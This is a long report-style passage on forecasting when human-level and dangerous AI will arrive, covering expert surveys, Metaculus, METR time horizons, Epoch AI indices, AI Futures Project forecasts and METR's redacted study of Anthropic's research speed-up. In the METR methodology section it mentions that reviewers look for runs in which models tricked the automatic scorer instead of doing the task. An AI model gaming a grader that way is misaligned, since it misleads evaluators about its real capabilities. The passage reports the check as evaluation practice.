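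Another difference in wording had a smaller but clearer effect. A randomly chosen half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated in how many years AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probabilities. Both questions ask for the same probability curve. For high-level machine intelligence, however, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among respondents given fixed probabilities and after 34 years among those given fixed periods.

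So the change of format moved the date by 17 years, more than developments in AI moved it between the two waves. The shift between waves is still better evidence than the date, because both waves used the same mix of formats. Even the half of the 2023 respondents with the later estimate, 34 years, expected human-level AI sooner than the combined 2022 sample, which estimated 37 years.

### The Metaculus forecast

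Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and update their forecasts at any time. Its best-known AI question, opened in August 2020, is when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* records the criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to identify the AI, assemble a complicated model car given a suitable robot body, average at least 90% on the MMLU exams, and solve programming problems to a high standard.

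In March 2023, GPT-4 was already close to meeting the MMLU requirement but nowhere near meeting the one for building a model car. The hardest requirement determines the arrival date, and it may have little to do with how dangerous a system is.

| When people forecast | Median arrival | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 years |
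| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | 4 years |

The 2020 figure comes from Sarma and colleagues, and the February 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The fall from fifty years to five is the most striking revision in any of these forecasts, but within a year the predicted date had moved three years later, and most of that change was later reversed. In the latest forecast, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of arrival before late March 2028 and the same chance of arrival after October 2036.

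Metaculus users have a good record on short-term questions with clear answers. Sarma and colleagues caution that this record may not extend to an unprecedented event, and that the users may be disproportionately technologists with similar views. They also note that a question with checkable criteria is usually narrower, and so easier to satisfy, than the idea behind it. This probably makes the Metaculus dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

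### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), while Grace's respondents needed about 15 minutes.

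In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel answered questions about artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

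The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. A panelist who gave all the experts' median answers would put the overall chance of arrival at 20% by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), reaching 50% only around 2057. The question is also about when the panelists would agree that AGI had arrived, which might be years after the system existed.

In the same year, one group expected general AI in about 2030 and another in about 2050 or later. A single demonstration of some of the listed skills would meet Metaculus's definition, while the panel's definition covers every kind of office work and sets a limit on cost. The participants also differ, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is real disagreement.

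The institute has had trouble with wording too. An earlier wave asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that events had matched a given scenario of AI progress, but the report presented the answers as the scenario's probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this, and the institute corrected its text. It also cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which respondents put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples of rare events for comparison, their median was about 750,000 times lower.

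### How earlier forecasts fared

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but some short-term forecasts have come due. In 2022, the institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity, and by 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI in fact achieved:

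| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters by a wide margin. Their four errors were related, because all four results in the table depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Anyone who didn't foresee that improvement was likely to get all four wrong. The same participants expected much more progress than occurred on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

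Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither their individual nor their combined forecasts beat a formula that just extended the current trend. The tournament also found no relationship between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a policymaker can't assume that the people who did best on benchmark questions are right about 2050.

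Other forecasters had already made the same mistake. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, recalled that progress on MATH and MMLU fell in the far tail of an earlier group's predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel also underestimated progress. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

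In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

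But some forecasters have done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise found the 2025 forecasts about right on benchmarks, but too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These forecasters' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, so they already expected rapid progress. Asterisk magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 32 milestones in Grace's 2016 survey and concluded that the researchers had on the whole got the pace "just right".

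### Does a shrinking forecast mean that AI will come sooner still?

A consistent forecaster can't conclude that her own expected date is still too late just because expected dates have moved so much closer since 2020. If she gives a 30% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2040, but expects to say 40% a year from now, she already believes that the evidence will justify 40%, and she should say 40% today. Her present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she may hold next year, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it, or p(now) = E[p(next year)].

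A consistent forecaster can still revise in the same direction many times. Someone who in 2020 gave very fast progress a 10% chance, and then saw one strong model after another, would have been right to move her date closer each time. Each revision would reflect surprising news, but wouldn't make the next piece of news more likely to move her date closer again.

The inference works only if forecasters habitually underreact to new evidence. The results on mathematics and programming suggest that many do. The accurate forecasts for 2025 suggest that those who underreact are mostly people who expected slow progress, and that applying the same correction to everyone would be wrong.

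The revisions have not all gone in one direction. The date in Grace's surveys for full automation of labour moved from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116. Respondents in the later waves put 15 of 18 milestones from the 2016 survey further into the future. In 2023, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI, a lower standard than the one in their main question, in January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported. That month has passed, and their median is now September 2027.

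The time remaining until general AI in the Metaculus forecast fell by about 45 years between 2020 and early 2025, or roughly ten years per year. Extending that trend leads to the absurd result that general AI would have arrived in the second half of 2025. The record gives people who forecast late dates a reason to move them somewhat earlier, but it doesn't show by how many years, because an AI can do better than expected on an exam and still be far from able to replace every worker.

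### Why experts disagree

Sarma and colleagues find that much of the disagreement about dates comes from different definitions, but that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree a lot. The central dispute is whether the methods behind today's models are enough to reach human-level AI. People who think they are, such as Amodei, expect it as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Others think it needs new inventions and give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan. Even he said in 2024 that human-level AI might take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

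Experts also disagree about what will happen once AI can do most AI research. Grace's respondents gave a median answer of about an even chance that the argument that such AI would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years is broadly correct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study about a milder speed-up, in which AI advances as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

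Some economists accept early dates for the technology but expect its effects to come much later. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Slow adoption is less reassuring about danger, since one attacker with access to a capable model may be enough to cause serious harm.

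Answers also depend on where people work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff see new models first, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. Sarma and colleagues mention that forecasters have long tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, a pattern that should worry anyone who relies on expert dates. Grace's 2023 respondents and the institute's 2026 experts both put it 24 years away.

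### Human-level AI and the next dangerous model

Nearly all of these questions are about AI that can do all or nearly all of what people can do. The March 2023 argument depended on the arrival date of a more limited system, the first successor to GPT-4 that could help cause severe harm. Sarma and colleagues write that dangerous capabilities in computer security, biology and persuasion may come before AGI, however AGI is defined.

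The surveys contain little about that earlier date. Among the 39 tasks in Grace's survey, the closest to a dangerous capability is finding and patching a security flaw, and none is about weapons. Her respondents estimated the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, but the only time limit in those questions was a hundred years. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked separately on biological risks from language models, and its panel has covered security, but the AGI dates people usually quote don't take either subject into account. Researchers can still want limits without agreeing on such a date. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models.

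Anthropic switched on its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, 19 months after Grace's respondents had put human-level AI in 2047. It restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month the institute began the survey that produced the date of 2050. Both dates may turn out to be right, but they are for a different event from the arrival of dangerous models. A legislator who had used either as the deadline for limits on such models would have set it more than twenty years too late.

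A more useful survey question in 2023 would have been when a laboratory would first be unable to rule out that its model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. Amodei came closest to answering it in his Senate testimony.

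## What trends in measured capability predict

Extending trends worked at least as well as expert judgment in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The best-known trend is the growth of METR's time horizon for software tasks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart of this growth helped start the campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

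### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. Tasks include writing a function and training a small machine-learning program, and an automatic scorer checks the answers. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacked enough valid human times for 29% of them and used an expert's value instead.

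Next, METR runs each AI model six times on each of the same tasks, with tools that let it write and run code. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scorer instead of doing the work.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

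Here α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how sharply its chances of success drop each time the task doubles in length. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). A model with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 256 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 37 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so someone who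 knows the code would often be faster.

### From GPT-4 to a working week

Most of the estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
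| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 hours | 1.0 to 2.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

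METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace, about four months, in 2024. The January 2026 revision left the long-run figure at 196 days, about six and a half months. But it lowered the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months.

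Some of the January change came from changes to the tasks rather than from progress in AI. METR had added 73 tasks and removed 15. With the new set, its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. Lowering the earlier estimate and raising the later one made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but the doubling time moved by a fifth when the tasks changed, so it depends partly on which tasks are used.

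### One extrapolation, two dates

Suppose the best horizon was 40 hours, or one work week, on 20 November 2026. If a month's work is four such weeks, or 160 hours, reaching it from 40 hours takes log₂(160/40) = 2 doublings. Reaching a year's work, or twelve such months, from 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings.

| Task length | If the horizon doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
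| One month | January 2028 | June 2027 |
| One year | February 2030 | July 2028 |

The two dates are seven months apart for a month-long task and 19 months apart for a year-long task, so the choice of rate matters more for targets further ahead.

The starting point is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human times it tried. But a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying that error to the 40-hour figure widens the range for a month-long task to between February 2027 and October 2028.

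If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, it would have reached about four and a half hours by November 2026. The reported value is roughly nine times as long, a level the seven-month trend would not have reached until September 2028. Nobody could have made this forecast in 2023, because METR had not yet invented the measure. But a legislator who adopted the seven-month trend when METR published it, and never revised it, would have expected today's value almost two years too late.

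Even people who work with the data every day have underestimated the trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. The November figure is about 40 hours, her 80th percentile, with a month left in the year.

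The faster rate fits recent models better, but it may not last. Laboratories got much of the recent gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They could expand it quickly because it had been a small part of their computing budgets. Once it takes up most of the budget, they can no longer speed up progress this way.

There is also an argument that the horizon will grow ever faster. As Todd explains it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review of the evidence from spring 2026, the planning and error correction that a model needs for a task of several weeks should also carry it through a task of several months. One of Todd's readers objected that human careers don't work that way, since becoming good at features that take weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project that lasts years.

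### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. GPT-4 failed almost all the long tasks, so there were plenty of failures. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot.

The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, while the rest had estimated times. Todd puts the longest task at 30 hours. When METR tested Opus 4.6, the top of the confidence interval was more than twelve times the bottom, compared with about four times for GPT-4. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update was partly meant to fix this,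 but timing skilled people on tasks that last weeks is slow and expensive, and models improve in the meantime.

Another problem is that METR's formula assumes each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon is within the flat stretch, so its successors' early gains were smaller than they look on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth was exponential, but they question how much progress each doubling represents.

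### A long horizon is not the same as danger

Events in 2025 show that a model's time horizon is only loosely connected to its danger. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which had an estimated horizon of 1.7 hours. OpenAI had released o3 a month earlier, with an estimated horizon of two hours, and had not treated it as "High" in biology. The intervals around these estimates overlap and the companies used different tests, so the comparison proves little about either model. But nobody could have used the horizons to decide which model needed protection against misuse. METR's tasks involve writing code, and helping a novice grow a pathogen requires other skills.

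Computer security is closer to what METR tests, and some of its tasks come from that field. Even there, the measures can grow at different rates. Todd gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about one hour, and METR's estimate for the early version of Mythos Preview was about three times as long. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the number of working attacks in Anthropic's Firefox test grew about ninetyfold. An attack that needs several steps fails if any one of them fails, so an ability can go from almost useless to reliable while the general trend continues as before.

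The horizon also does not account for safeguards or whether anyone would use the model to do harm. It can exaggerate how useful a model is at ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. In its November update, METR added some tasks that need judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

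The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from such benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the horizons he projected for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from his having to estimate horizons from a different index, and some internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, a factor of 33 is five doublings, or about three years at the seven-month rate, so anyone forecasting the automation of real jobs needs to account for this gap. It matters less for danger, because breaking into a computer system has a clear test of success, and models do best at tasks of that kind.

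### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) studied this question using four measures. These were METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one number; a combination of several mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, which means steady progress. The most extreme was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀. A flexible curve can match almost any past data, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later results. It fitted the curve to the early results only, measured its error over the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process.

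Three of the measures showed acceleration. Two separate straight lines fit them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models such as o1, which started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. A single line fit WeirdML best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not trained for. It could also be because there was only one year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which would have made a change of pace hard to detect.

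"Acceleration" could mean that the pace of progress increased once, around 2024, and has been steady since, as two straight lines would imply, or that it keeps increasing, as a hyperbola would. Several of the steeper curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. It also cautioned that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

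The latest index scores are high even by the faster trend. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Five points is roughly four months of progress at the average pace since September 2024, about 14 points a year. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record.

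One model's scores are weak evidence of a change in the trend. When Mythos Preview came out in April, Anthropic's version of the index suggested six months of progress in two, but outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale put it on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the apparent jump were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. Models with high scores can also fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

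### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Forecasting powerful AI from a trend requires deciding how far the trend has to go. The AI Futures Project has tried harder than anyone to do this in public. In April 2025 its researchers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027. The AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, follows by the end of that year.

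Their forecasting model uses "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The researchers estimate how much would be needed to produce an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model also includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which improves the algorithms and makes effective compute grow faster still. Each forecaster enters a range of values for every uncertain quantity, and the computer simulates thousands of possible futures to estimate when the milestones will arrive.

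At first the researchers used METR's horizon to set the amount of effective compute needed for an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) calls the weaknesses of this method "huge". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how fast the trend will bend upward. So the researchers added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

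The second is their favourite, and its simplest version takes one line. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding, so that u − 1 is the gain. If the gain doubles every D months, the time left is

D × log₂((u at automation − 1) / (u today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median values were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 at automation and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The weak point is today's speed-up, because estimates of it differ widely. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's employees, surveyed about their own productivity, had put it at about 4. With 1.2 the formula gives May 2029, and with 4 it gives September 2027, 20 months earlier.

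Each author then combined the methods with other evidence. These were their August dates for an automated coder, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

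All three medians were later than in *AI 2027*. The project had moved its dates back by several years at the end of 2025, when it rebuilt its model and assumed a smaller speedup in research before AI could fully automate coding. The August forecasts moved slightly earlier, and the forecasters judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

That lasted less than three months. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had accelerated progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of the August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The acceleration also came five months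 earlier than in *AI 2027*.

The authors now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is a big change for Lifland, who in August gave even odds that an automated coder, a lower bar, would take until 2030. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

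They estimated the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. They also ran the August model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 moved the dates later, because a rise from that level implies slower growth than in the futures this requirement ruled out.

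### How much the revisions count against the model

The forecast dates moved later and then earlier again, but changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. The authors want AI companies to pause, and a near date helps their case, yet they published later dates when their analysis supported them. Others were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

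The size of the miss is more troubling. Imagine a reader in August who gave the model an 80% chance of being about right, and a 20% chance to some rival view on which a 1.7-fold acceleration by November had a 30% chance. After learning of the acceleration, that reader should trust the model much less:

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 35%

The filtered forecast of February 2027 doesn't account for this. It uses the same model but includes only the few futures that match what happened. Those futures come from combinations of assumptions that the authors had considered very unlikely, so the result depends on the part of the model they had the least reason to make accurate. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

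Alternatively, the measurement could be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the bottom of that range, AI would have sped progress up by a factor of only about 1.2, roughly what Todd had estimated in the spring. The November revision would then be a mistake, because the August model would have been fine.

Agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks. In August the authors were encouraged that three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave similar answers, but all three fed into the same model of what happens next. The November update's ways of arriving at 2027 also overlap, since most rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

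A model like this is most useful for showing which facts would change the forecast, and much less reliable for predicting a single date. In August it showed that the speed-up from AI mattered more than another point on METR's chart, and in November a change in that speed-up did shift the forecasts. The early ends of the forecasts were steadier than the medians. In August the three authors' median dates for an automated coder were 26 months apart, but the dates by which they gave it a 10% chance were within five months of one another, all in the first half of 2027. Someone who had prepared for those early dates would have had little to change in November.

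## Evidence from inside the laboratories in 2026

The forecasts that in November moved to 2027 depend largely on what METR saw at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside for eleven weeks, then kept most of the evidence secret. Google DeepMind published figures on its own research that point to a much smaller effect. Two groups of researchers also tested how well AI does research without people.

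### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The team did not try the unreleased models.

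Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. Some members disagreed, and a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised the team.

The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data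 about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out that progress has barely sped up.

The figure also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR could not say whether this was because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's scores for models that Anthropic had not released made a lasting change in pace look more likely. Without them, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in the system card of one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to 1.9.

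The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project used the same figure in its November forecast.

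Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

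A 12-fold gain for each person can mean a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half to training runs that AI cannot shorten. The project then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 54% of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

As METR understood it, AI could not yet make large contributions to the most important parts of training without people. But Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this could happen soon. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

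### What Anthropic kept secret

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose the removals. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

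This information matters for judging urgency because a doubled pace is much more alarming if AI is causing it and nothing is about to slow it down. On both points the public has METR's conclusion without most of the reasons, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Full publication might not have settled the matter, however. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about them.

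METR also disclosed some reasons to question its own position. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

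Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. It is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a legislature that can read it in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

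By METR's dating, the faster pace began around October 2025. The public got METR's estimate of it 13 months later.

### What Anthropic said about itself

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of its staff. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

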